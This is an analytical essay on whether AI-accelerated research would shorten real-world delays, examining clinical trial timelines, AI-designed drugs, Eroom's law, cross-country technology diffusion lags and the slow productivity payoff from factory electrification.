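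Recruitment is slow even for small trials. Enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 months in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials. A Phase 2 trial in China of rentosertib, an AI-designed drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a fatal scarring of the lungs), treated each patient for only 12 weeks. *Preliminary phase 2a readout for a novel drug*, published by Springer Nature Communities, reports that enrolment began in April 2023 and the last patient's final visit was in August 2024. The 21 sites needed about a year to find 71 patients, an average of one patient per site every four months.

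Part of the ten years passes between trials, while companies analyse results, raise money and decide whether to continue. These gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Combining phases can remove a gap. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* describes a shared trial for several drugs against ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that combines Phases 2 and 3, with about 160 patients per drug and six months of follow-up. Testing one drug this way takes 37 months and costs about $21 million, while separate Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials typically take 6.7 years. Some of the difference may come from the ALS trial's small size and short follow-up.

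Clinical trials are hard to classify under the objection from historical lags, which separates research from the causes of delay outside it. A trial is itself research, because nobody knows whether the drug works until the trial ends. AI that automated research in Karnofsky's broad sense could design the trial, choose the hospitals and analyse the results, but a trial that tracks patients' decline over a year would still take at least a year.

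### How often animal results lead to treatments

Most treatments that researchers test in animals are never approved for patients. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Of the 281 treatments first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, half had reached a study in people, 40% had reached a randomised trial, and 5% had won approval.

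Among treatments that reached each stage, the median time from the first animal study was 5 years to any human study, 7 years to a randomised trial and 10 years to approval. The 10-year figure is very uncertain because only 14 of the 367 treatments were approved. Its 95% confidence interval starts at 4 years, and the researchers could not estimate an upper limit.

A ten-year median for the whole path also looks short when clinical development alone takes ten years. This is partly because the sample includes surgery, diets and existing drugs tried against new diseases, all of which may need less development than a new drug. For 49 treatments, the first human study came before the first animal study. The ten-year median also has a later starting point than the 24-year median for medical interventions, which runs from the first description of a substance.

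Ineichen and colleagues also reported 86% "concordance" between animal and human results. They compared the proportions of studies with positive results, which were 79% in animals and 62% in people, and their pooled estimate of the ratio between them was 0.86. This doesn't mean that 86% of treatments that worked in animals also worked in people. Only half of the randomised trials were positive.

Animal experiments often differ from medical practice. Researchers have tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4. Only 1% of the treatments for circulatory diseases, which included stroke, had been approved.

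*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* examined 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for sudden injuries and found that 20% had led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs that reached trials and had a known outcome, only three were clear successes, meaning new drugs that regulators approved for the injury studied. Another four succeeded with caveats, and 29 had approval only for a different condition.

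### Eroom's law

In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues described a long decline in what drug companies got for their research money. Since 1950, the number of new drugs approved by the FDA per billion dollars of research and development spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years. They called this Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards, because Moore's law describes the exponential improvement of computer chips. As a formula,

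D(t) = D(1950) × 2^(−(t − 1950) / 9)

where D is the number of new drugs per billion dollars. Sixty years of this decline reduce D about a hundredfold.

Laboratory tools improved enormously over the same period. Scannell notes in a later essay for the OECD that the cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster than the cost of computing. The 2012 paper estimated that the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. The paper proposed four causes for the decline:

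- A new drug has to improve on every good drug already available, including cheap generics. Scannell and his colleagues called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because new songs would be hard to sell if they had to be better than the Beatles and the old records were free.
- Regulators demand more evidence after each safety disaster, such as the birth defects caused by thalidomide, and rarely relax their demands later.
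- Companies responded to high profits by adding staff and projects, so spending grew faster than the number of new drugs.
- Companies came to rely on choosing a target from basic research and screening huge numbers of molecules against it. They overestimated how often this would produce a drug that worked in people.

If a shortage of molecules had been the main limit, such large improvements in making and testing them should have raised the number of drugs per dollar. Austin (2021), in *Opportunities and challenges in translational science*, similarly describes drug development as more than 20 steps, each of which loses candidates, and argues that adding more starting material does little unless the worst steps improve. By 2021, scientists understood the molecular basis of almost 7,000 diseases, up from fewer than 20 forty years earlier, yet fewer than 600 diseases had any approved treatment.

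This is good evidence that more molecules and more basic findings were not enough, but weaker evidence about lags. Eroom's law measures cost, and the third cause would reduce the number of drugs per dollar even if each drug arrived as quickly as before. The law also does not rule out that better research could help. AI that could identify which targets matter in people would address the fourth cause, but would do little about competition from old drugs or regulators' demands.

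The decline also seems to have stopped. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel and colleagues, including Scannell, found that the number of new drugs per dollar began to rise after about 2010. They thought better information about diseases and targets had helped companies choose projects. Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), in *Journal Club*, point out that the original paper's data ended in 2010, just when the trend appears to have turned.

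The FDA approved an average of 25 new drugs a year from 2000 to 2010, 34 a year from 2011 to 2017 and about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*. It approved 46 in 2025. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide that year, 30 of them only in China, according to the IQVIA Institute.

These counts don't show how much companies spent developing the drugs, and success rates have been less encouraging. Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller found in *Trends in clinical success rates* that the share of Phase 1 drugs reaching the market fell from 16.4% in the late 1990s to 7.5% in 2008–2011, then recovered to 11.6% in 2012–2014. That fits a turning point around 2010. But more recent figures in pharmaphorum, from a different database, show another fall. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* attributes this fall to harder biological problems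 and to many companies competing in the same fields.

The recovery has therefore come at least partly from more attempts, but clinical development of a drug still took as long in 2025 as in 2022.

### How much sooner would drugs arrive?

*TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives three to five years as the industry's usual time from target to candidate. If that step takes four years, animal tests take one, and trials and approval take ten, a successful drug takes 15 years. AI that could find a target and design a candidate instantly, but left everything else unchanged, would cut this by 27%, to 11 years.

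Better candidates save time in another way. Each successful drug still takes 15 years, but patients wait through fewer failures before one succeeds. Suppose projects that will reach human trials start at random, at an average rate of r per year, and each has a chance p of success once it gets there. The expected time until the first approval is then

1 / (r × p) + T

where T is the time from target to approval for a successful drug. The first term is the wait until someone starts a project that will eventually succeed. The table assumes one new project a year for a disease and, at first, a 6.7% chance of success.

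| Change | Wait for a project that will succeed | Discovery and animal tests | Trials and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| Candidates take no time to find | 15 years | 1 year | 10 years | 26 years |
| Phase 1 success rises by half | 10 years | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| Overall success doubles | 7.5 years | 5 years | 10 years | 22.5 years |
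| Candidates take no time and overall success doubles | 7.5 years | 1 year | 10 years | 18.5 years |

For this disease, doubling the success rate saves 7.5 years, almost twice as much as making discovery instant. In a crowded field, instant discovery saves more. With ten new projects a year, the initial wait is only 1.5 years, so doubling the success rate saves about nine months, while instant discovery still saves four years.

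AI might also increase the number of projects a year. Raising it from one to four would save 11 years in the example, but only if companies could pay for four times as many trials and find enough patients for them. Even with unlimited candidates that never failed, the first approval would still take 11 years, because the animal tests and human trials would take as long as before.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

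AI-discovered drugs have done well in Phase 1 trials but have not yet shown an advantage in Phase 2. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that 75 AI-discovered molecules had entered trials since 2015, and 67 of them were still in trials in 2023. Their success rate in Phase 1 was close to 90%, compared with 40–65% for drugs historically. In Phase 2 it was about 40%, which is normal.

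A newer comparison found a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a small set of programmes at young companies, each with confirmed use of AI. Over the latest three years, 75% succeeded in Phase 1, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI, while Phase 2 success rates were about the same. Too few had completed Phase 3 to compare, and success rates across the industry had not changed.

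*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains the pattern by what each phase tests. Success in Phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule, including how safe it is and how the body handles it, and AI seems good at designing molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the disease. AI may explain less of the pattern than this suggests, because many of these drugs act on targets that scientists already understood well, so they may have been less likely to cause safety problems however they were designed.

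Rentosertib is a harder test because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose its target as well as its structure. The drug blocks TNIK, a protein involved in scarring. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company took about 18 months to go from the target to a candidate. It then tested the drug in a Phase 1 trial with 78 healthy people.

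Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) published the Phase 2 results in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. The trial assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that after 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The difference is larger than the roughly 80 millilitres that TechBio 3.0 gives as the smallest change that matters to patients. Side effects included rare cases of liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

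The result is promising but uncertain. The trial mainly tested safety, and each group had only about 18 patients. Groups that small can reliably detect only a difference about as large as the normal variation between patients, according to the formula for trial size.

The Phase 3 trial should give a much clearer answer. Insilico Medicine plans to enrol 320 patients, treat them for 52 weeks and compare how fast their lung capacity declines. In September 2026 the company announced that the first patient had received a dose, and called the trial the first Phase 3 test of a drug designed with generative AI. At the Phase 2 trial's recruitment rate, enrolling 320 patients would take almost five years. At three times that rate, it would take about 20 months, and the last patient would finish treatment in spring 2029.

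## How new technologies spread among users and countries

Approval lets a company sell a drug, but the drug helps patients only once doctors prescribe it. Every new product has to go through this stage, called diffusion. Economists have measured it in two main ways. Some track the share of possible users who have adopted a technology, and others estimate how many years after its invention it reached each country. Those lags average more than 40 years. They are a poor guide to how soon a technology changes the first country to adopt it, although they seem to support the objection from historical lags.

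### The S-shaped curve

In 1957 Zvi Griliches published a study of hybrid corn, a higher-yielding maize that American seed companies produced by crossing inbred lines. He found that the share of each state's corn land planted with hybrid seed rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approached a ceiling. Farmers in Iowa switched years before farmers in Alabama, but adoption followed this S-shaped curve in both states. Later studies found the same pattern for many other technologies, according to *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter in a 2026 report by the World Intellectual Property Organization.

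The usual formula for the curve is the logistic:

Y(t) = M / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here Y(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by year t, M is the ceiling on that share, b is the speed of adoption, and a sets the curve's position in time. Adoption reaches half of M when t = −a/b. It takes 4.4/b years to rise from 10% to 90% of M, or ten years if b is 0.44.

The ceiling, M, can't be determined from early figures. While Y is far below M, the curve is almost the same as M × e^(a + bt), which grows exponentially at the rate b. A technology that will eventually reach 20% of its possible users can therefore grow at first almost exactly like one that will reach 90%.

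### Why adoption follows this curve

One explanation is that people adopt a technology after learning about it from its users. New adoption in a year then depends on how many people already use the technology and how many still could:

new adoption per year = b × Y × (1 − Y/M)

Suppose b is 0.44 and everyone could eventually adopt the technology. When 1% of people have it, another 0.4% of people adopt it in a year. This rises to 11% when half have it and falls to 2% when 95% have it. This equation produces exactly the logistic curve.

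Differences between adopters can produce a similar curve even if nobody learns from anyone else. Suppose a harvesting machine pays for itself only on farms above a certain size, and its price falls steadily. The few very large farms buy it first. Sales peak when the price falls far enough for medium-sized farms, which are the most common, and the smallest farms buy last.

Griliches emphasised expected profit. Seed companies had to breed hybrid corn separately for each region, and they started where they expected to sell the most. Farmers then switched faster where hybrid seed increased their profits more. Part of Alabama's delay was therefore spent on plant breeding, which would count as research in Karnofsky's broad sense. Profits can also change as a technology spreads, because early adopters may win the best customers and later ones may face prices already lowered by competition.

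All these mechanisms can produce an S-shaped curve, so a good fit doesn't show which one caused it. The mechanism matters for what AI could speed up. WIPO suggests that large language models may help technologies spread by making technical information easier to find and apply. That would help a farmer who doesn't know about a machine, but not one who knows about it and can't afford it.

Regulation also affects how fast a technology spreads. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* found that genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States but only five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had a simpler approval process. These periods exclude the time before approval; genetically modified crops took an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval.

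### Estimating when a technology reached a country

Few countries have long records of which firms or households use a technology. Records of quantities, such as the number of telephones or the amount of electricity produced, are more common. But these combine the number of users with how much each one uses, and they usually don't follow a logistic curve.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used the curvature of such records to estimate when a technology arrived. A simplified version of the formula is

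log y(t) = A + g × t + c × log(t − v − D)

where y(t) is a country's use of the technology in year t, after an adjustment for national income, and v is the year of invention. D is the adoption lag, so v + D is the year of arrival. A sets the country's level of use. The trend g and the coefficient c differ between technologies but are the same for every country.

The last term adds c divided by the number of years since arrival to the annual growth rate, so use grows quickly just after arrival and more slowly later. If c is 1, the term adds about 20% a year after five years and 5% a year after 20. With the same c, if a country's telephone use in 1920 was growing 10% a year faster than the long-run trend, the formula implies that telephones arrived there ten years earlier, in 1910. The telephone dates from 1876, so the adoption lag is 34 years.

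This works only if the records include some of the early, curved part of the path and countries' curves have the same shape. Comin and Mestieri (2017) tested the second condition in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* by letting the shape vary, and found no significant difference from the common curve in 94% of cases.

Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years. Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 42 years.

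### WIPO's 2026 estimates

WIPO's economists extended this work to mobile networks, electric cars, and wind and solar power. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, covered 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. They kept an estimate only if it was statistically precise and did not place a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. The last column of the table shows how many of the countries with data had estimates that met both conditions.

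| Technology | Starting date | Average lag | Countries kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 49 of 139 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 73 of 118 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 35 of 62 |
| Heart surgery | 1968 | 13 years | 16 of 17 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 63 of 64 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years | 21 of 26 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 43 of 45 |
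| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | 8 years | 23 of 110 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 years | 43 of 87 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 32 of 54 |

Newer technologies have generally arrived sooner. The type of technology explains about twice as much of the variation in lags as the country does. WIPO attributes the slow spread of electric cars partly to their need for charging points and stronger electricity grids.

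### The first countries to adopt

The 41-year average gives every estimate the same weight, so an estimate for Malawi counts as much as one for the United States. Only 347 of the 1,275 estimates that Fink and colleagues kept are for the 17 advanced economies. Their fitted trends imply typical lags of about 26 years in advanced economies and 44 in developing ones for a technology invented in 1882, and about 13 years in both groups for one invented in 1980.

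Even the lag for advanced economies is an average that includes countries that adopted well after the first. WIPO dates electricity from 1882, when Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York, so the lag in the first countries was close to zero by definition. The 49-year lag also excludes the long delay between electricity's arrival in the United States and its effect on American productivity.

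Figures from the International Energy Agency, which WIPO reproduces, are more useful for leading countries. They show how long energy technologies took to go from prototype to market, and then to reach 1% of the market in the first country to do so.

| Technology and country | Prototype to market | Market to a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| LED lights, United Kingdom | 10 years | 10 years |
| Nuclear power, France | 18 years | 6 years |
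| Wind power, Denmark | 21 years | 10 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries for cars, Norway | 29 years | 6 years |
| Solar power, Germany | 29 years | 25 years |
| Iron made without a blast furnace, United States | 62 years | 8 years |

Early adoption took no longer than getting to market in any of these cases. This is some evidence against the premise that most of the delay lies outside research, if research includes engineering. But a 1% share is far too small to affect a whole economy, and all six technologies succeeded. The dates are also uncertain. Gross and colleagues put solar power's market introduction in Germany eight years later than the date used here.

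### Problems with the estimates

Like the tracing studies, these averages leave out failures. Comin and Mestieri chose their 25 technologies from a database of 104, partly because good data existed for both rich and poor countries. The averages also leave out any country that has never adopted the technology. Heart surgery seems to have spread almost four times as fast as electricity, but its 13-year average covers only 16 countries.

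Some of the estimates may show when records began instead of when a technology arrived. WIPO dates the tractor to 1892, and about half the countries have an estimated lag of 69 years, which puts its arrival there in 1961. The estimates for fertiliser also cluster at 1961, the year the UN's main agricultural statistics begin. The formula cannot give an arrival date later than the first recorded use, because it would then involve the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined. Many of these estimates are therefore probably the latest date the formula allows, and farmers may have been using tractors long before.

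The evidence for very short lags since 1990 comes entirely from 2G, 3G and 4G. These are successive versions of one technology, and phone companies could often put new equipment on existing masts. Fink and colleagues measured each network's spread by the number of people within range, whether or not they had a phone that could use it. They also discarded 87 of the 110 estimates for 2G. For 4G, at least a tenth of the estimates they kept put its arrival a year or more before its invention. Since the data end in 2023, no lag for 4G could be longer than 14 years.

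The starting dates are inconsistent too. WIPO dates each mobile generation from its first public commercial service, but it counts from a 1973 General Motors prototype for electric cars and from the 1954 Bell Laboratories cell for solar power. On average, the estimates put the arrival of both technologies in 2010, the year Nissan introduced the Leaf. The average lag for electric cars would be about zero if counted from the Leaf and more than a century if counted from the electric cars sold in the 1890s. For solar power, the lag falls from 56 years to 19 if counted from the date Gross and colleagues give for market introduction.

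### The figure for generative AI

WIPO says that generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and plots it near zero on the same chart as the estimated lags. *The AI Era Is Here. But Will It Reach Everyone?* (Qi, 2026), a post on WIPO's website, puts the figure at four days, compared with 120 years for ships, but does not explain how the four-day figure was calculated.

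The figure did not come from the curvature method, which WIPO says it did not apply to generative AI because long-run data do not yet exist. For the claim about the first few days, WIPO cites a study of how people use ChatGPT. It also uses *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2025), which studies website traffic. The United States accounted for more than 70% of traffic to generative AI services at launch and about 25% a month later.

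The traffic figures are good evidence that a service people can open in a web browser crosses borders quickly. But they can't be compared with the 49 years for electricity, because they show when the first users appeared, while the 49 years is an estimate from decades of national output. Measured by first users, electricity also spread fast. A company was lighting arc lamps in Shanghai in 1882, the year from which WIPO dates the technology, so China's lag would be zero. The lag for generative AI also leaves out the research that led to it, because it is counted from a public release.

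### Arrival and intensity of use

Shanghai's electric lamps did little for China's economy in 1882 because hardly anyone in the country had electricity. A technology's economic effect depends on how intensively a country uses it after adopting it. In the formula for adoption lags, later arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use shifts it down. Two countries that adopt a technology in the same year can therefore differ permanently in how much they gain from it. Intensity of use depends on a country's income, skills and infrastructure, and on whether its firms reorganise their work around the technology.

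Developing economies seem to use technologies about 43% as intensively as advanced ones, based on estimates by Fink and colleagues. They report 53%, but that figure averages all 1,275 estimates, including those for the advanced economies, which the method sets at 100% on average. The 43% leaves that group out. Comin and Mestieri had earlier put the figure for non-Western countries at 47%.

Differences between countries in how intensively they used new technologies grew, even as the gap in arrival times narrowed. Comin and Mestieri found that non-Western countries' relative intensity of use fell by about 0.5% for each year later that a technology was invented. At that rate, relative use would be about 39% lower for a technology invented a century after another. Fink and colleagues found a slower decline, of about 0.3% a year, for technologies invented before 1990.

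They also found that the gap began to close after 1990, but this again depends on the three mobile generations. They estimate that the average country's 4G level is 135% of the advanced-economy level. Nearly everyone in rich countries is already within range of a 4G network, so the extra 35% probably comes from the adjustment for national income. The gap is still wide for 5G, which 12% of Africans and 74% of Europeans had access to in 2023, according to WIPO.

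Comin and Mestieri used a growth model to calculate how these differences would affect incomes. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew almost fourfold. Differences in the spread of technology alone would have made it grow 2.9-fold. Later arrival explained much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explained the divergence in the twentieth. The calculation does not show why poorer countries used technologies less. A lack of roads and power lines, for example, could have reduced both their use of technology and their incomes.

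## Electricity and the delay before productivity rises

The United States was one of the first countries with a public electricity supply, but its manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's first power stations opened. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990 by comparing it with the slow effect of computers on productivity. Later researchers have disputed how long individual factories had to wait for gains from electricity.

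Public electricity supply itself came 51 years after Michael Faraday's 1831 discovery of electromagnetic induction, in which a changing magnetic field produces a current in a wire. In the 1860s inventors developed the self-excited dynamo, a generator that uses some of its own current to power its magnets. The Belgian Zénobe Gramme built the first commercially successful one, according to *Electric Power and Light Industry*. Edison's Pearl Street Station in New York began supplying customers on 4 September 1882. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* reports that about a fifth of U.S. homes still had no electric lights in 1940.

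### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine usually turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried power from these shafts to shorter ones and then down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs this system from the reports of engineers who worked with it. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took a third to three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

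Manufacturers probably began using electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could use power from a dam upriver, but work moved through the building as before.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to use group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. A factory could run one group while the others stood idle, and could put departments in separate wings that a long shaft could not easily reach. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving reduced total costs by less than 1%.

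The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry heavy parts to any machine, and more light reached the floor. Earlier factories often had several storeys, to keep every machine near the engine, and structures strong enough to hold up the shafts. Unit drive made it practical to build light, single-storey factories in which materials moved in a line from one machine to the next.

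In 1901 Francis Crocker, an engineer at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' experience with powering machinery by electric motors. Many reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The typical gain could have been smaller, because Crocker was speaking to fellow enthusiasts and the manufacturers who reported results may have been the most successful.

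Devine's figures show how slowly electric motors replaced steam engines and water wheels. Both productivity indexes in the table equal 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919, manufacturing output rose by 41%, while hours worked rose by 25% and capital by 71%. Over the next ten years, output rose by 64%, while hours fell by 5% and capital rose by only 8%. With the weight on capital (α) set at 0.3, these figures imply that total factor productivity grew by about 0.2% a year in the first decade and about 5% in the second. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) gives almost the same rates, 0.2% and 5.3%.

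### Why factories waited

David's main explanation is that old factories were still worth running. The owner of a working factory compares its running costs with those of a new one plus the cost of building it. Suppose an old factory spends $60 on wages and $30 on materials per unit, a total of $90. A new electric factory needs a quarter less labour, so it spends $45 on wages and $30 on materials, but the building and machines add $20, which brings the total to $95. The owner therefore keeps the old factory. A company without a factory has to pay for a building either way, so it chooses the electric design.

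Electrification was therefore easiest in growing industries. Devine found that power companies sold more successfully to firms building new plants than to firms that already generated their own power. Some old equipment lasted a long time; a shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

Purchased electricity was also expensive at first for large users. Small workshops could often buy electricity for less than it cost to run a small steam engine, but large steam engines were efficient, which made it hard for utilities to offer a lower price. In 1909, 64% of factories' motor capacity ran on electricity the factories generated themselves. Steam turbines then made large power stations much cheaper to build and run, and alternating current let companies send power over long distances. The real price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially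 after about 1914, and by 1919 purchased power drove 57% of factories' motor capacity.

Few people knew how to use the new system well. Engineers were still debating the merits of group and unit drive in 1926, and a specialist at General Electric wrote that choosing between them was difficult without knowing all the conditions in a factory. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to design and install the systems free of charge, partly because buying a motor alone did not raise output.

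Factories and their machines also needed new designs. In 1904 the largest lathe makers had adapted only about 30% of their models for individual motors. Unit drive required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its machine's peak demand, while a shared motor had to meet only its group's average demand. Cheap alternating-current motors reduced the cost of this extra capacity, but their speed was hard to vary. They became more useful as manufacturers adopted specialised machines that ran at nearly constant speed.

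These causes only partly support the premise that most of the delay comes from outside research. Research in Karnofsky's broad sense would include developing turbines, motors and machine tools, and much of the work of designing a better factory, but not waiting for a usable building to become unprofitable.

### How much of the surge came from electricity

David estimated in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) that growth in electric motor capacity could account for about half of the 1920s acceleration in manufacturing productivity, or roughly 2.5 of the 5 percentage points by which annual growth increased.

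The estimate is large for the amount of new electrification in the 1920s. An extra 2.5% a year adds up to 28% over ten years, but the electric share of capacity rose by only 25 percentage points. If the gains had come only from newly electrified factories, their productivity would have had to more than double. The electric share had also risen by 28 points in the 1910s, when productivity hardly grew. David's account therefore also depends on factories that already had motors moving from group drive to unit drive. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on how many factories used each system. Devine inferred from textbooks, engineers' debates and the design of machine tools that unit drive became common after the First World War.

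David and Wright later argued that technology alone was an inadequate explanation. Immigration from Europe averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, but the war interrupted it and new laws then restricted it. After 1920, the hourly wage in industry relative to general prices was 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective and tried to keep workers longer.

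Higher wages also made old factories less attractive. In the earlier example, a 50% rise in wages raises the old factory's cost to $120 per unit and the new one's to $117.50, so replacing the old factory becomes worthwhile. The two causes are hard to separate because each strengthened the other.

Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, as one would expect if the gains had a common cause. David and Wright compare this to yeast, which makes a whole loaf rise, as opposed to mushrooms, which appear in scattered places. In *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer made new estimates for the whole American economy from 1899 to 1941. They also found broad growth, but attributed it to many different innovations rather than to electricity or any other dominant technology.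 Their study covers much more than factories, so it is stronger evidence against electricity as the main source of national growth than against David's account of manufacturing.

### Other countries and individual factories

If electrification raised productivity, countries that electrified later should have seen the gains later. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, tested this with data from the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan. In 1925 British and German factories used about as much electricity per worker as American factories had in 1912. Output per worker in British manufacturing grew by 1.5% a year from 1913 to 1929 and 2.5% a year from 1929 to 1937, so growth accelerated roughly when expected. In Germany, growth was not clearly faster than in earlier periods of fast growth. They concluded that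 electrification may have been necessary for faster growth but was not sufficient where war, inflation and economic controls had disrupted the economy.

They also dated the American acceleration from about 1906 rather than the 1920s, which would cut the delay after Pearl Street to 24 years. The evidence for this date is weaker than for a surge in the 1920s. It comes from a statistical method that separates the long-term trend from the business cycle, and such methods can spread a sudden jump over neighbouring years. The figures Devine used show no sign of acceleration, with output per hour growing by 1.3% a year from 1899 to 1909 and 1.1% from 1909 to 1919.

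Japan electrified quickly because it had less old equipment to replace. Many small weaving workshops went straight from hand looms to looms with electric motors. By 1930, Japanese factories had moved further from steam to electricity than American ones, according to research that David and Wright cite. The timing of the productivity gains is uncertain. David and Wright's figures show productivity growing fastest in the 1920s, while Ristuccia and Solomou found that most of the gain in output per worker came after 1927.

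*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct challenge to the idea of a long delay. It found that American factories gained from electricity quickly and kept the gains. The researchers used data on industries in each county from 1890 to 1940 to check whether energy-intensive industries near early hydroelectric plants outperformed other industries and places. Industries that had needed a lot of energy before electrification stood to gain most from it, and places near the plants could get it sooner. Output per worker did rise quickly, and firms soon invested more and reorganised. Productivity rose without an increase in jobs where firms had been large, while both output and employment grew where firms had been small.

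Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used new data on individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926 and found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not, with mixed effects on workers. Better-managed firms may have been more likely to electrify, so a simple comparison may exaggerate the effect.

Factories could have gained quickly from electricity even though national productivity took a long time to rise. Fiszbein and colleagues' method depends on places where electricity arrived early, so it mostly leaves out the wait for a power supply. If most factories gained soon after they electrified, the national delay came mainly from the time it took electricity to reach them and become worth adopting. In that case, cheaper power or cheaper buildings would have shortened the delay more than faster learning inside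 each factory. The local studies do not explain why national productivity grew so much faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s, even though electrification spread just as quickly in both decades. The change to unit drive and the rise in wages remain plausible reasons.

### The productivity J-curve

Productivity statistics can also make a delay look longer than it is. Firms invest in redesign and training to use a new technology, but national accounts measure much of this spending poorly or leave it out. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show that this makes productivity growth look too low while firms make these investments and too high when they later benefit from them. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

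Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For two years, ten of them work on a new layout instead of making goods. The layout then lets every worker make 5% more.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers on the new layout | Goods made | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 1.05 |

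Measured productivity falls by 10% in the second year, although everyone is still doing useful work. It rises by almost 17% in the fourth year, even though workers make only 5% more than at the start. If the accounts valued the work on the layout at the output those workers would otherwise have produced, output per worker would stay at 1.00 for three years and then rise to 1.05. Even that 5% is partly a return on the two years of investment. A full calculation of total factor productivity would count the new layout as capital, like a machine.

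Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this idea to computers in the United States. After they adjusted for unmeasured investment related to hardware and software, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. In the 2018 version of the paper, they put the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004. The gap therefore grew by about 0.3% a year, which is too little to explain the slowdown of about 1.5 percentage points a year after 2004. Because the official figures had also understated growth before 2004, the adjustment explains even less of the slowdown than the 0.3% suggests.

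The J-curve also explains only part of the delay with electricity. Before 1919 many factories added motors while keeping their old shafts and belts, which increased their capital without raising output much. The statistics counted both sets of equipment, so mismeasurement doesn't explain this part of the delay. Firms presumably also spent time on reorganisation that nobody recorded, but the J-curve estimates are for computers, so they don't show how much.

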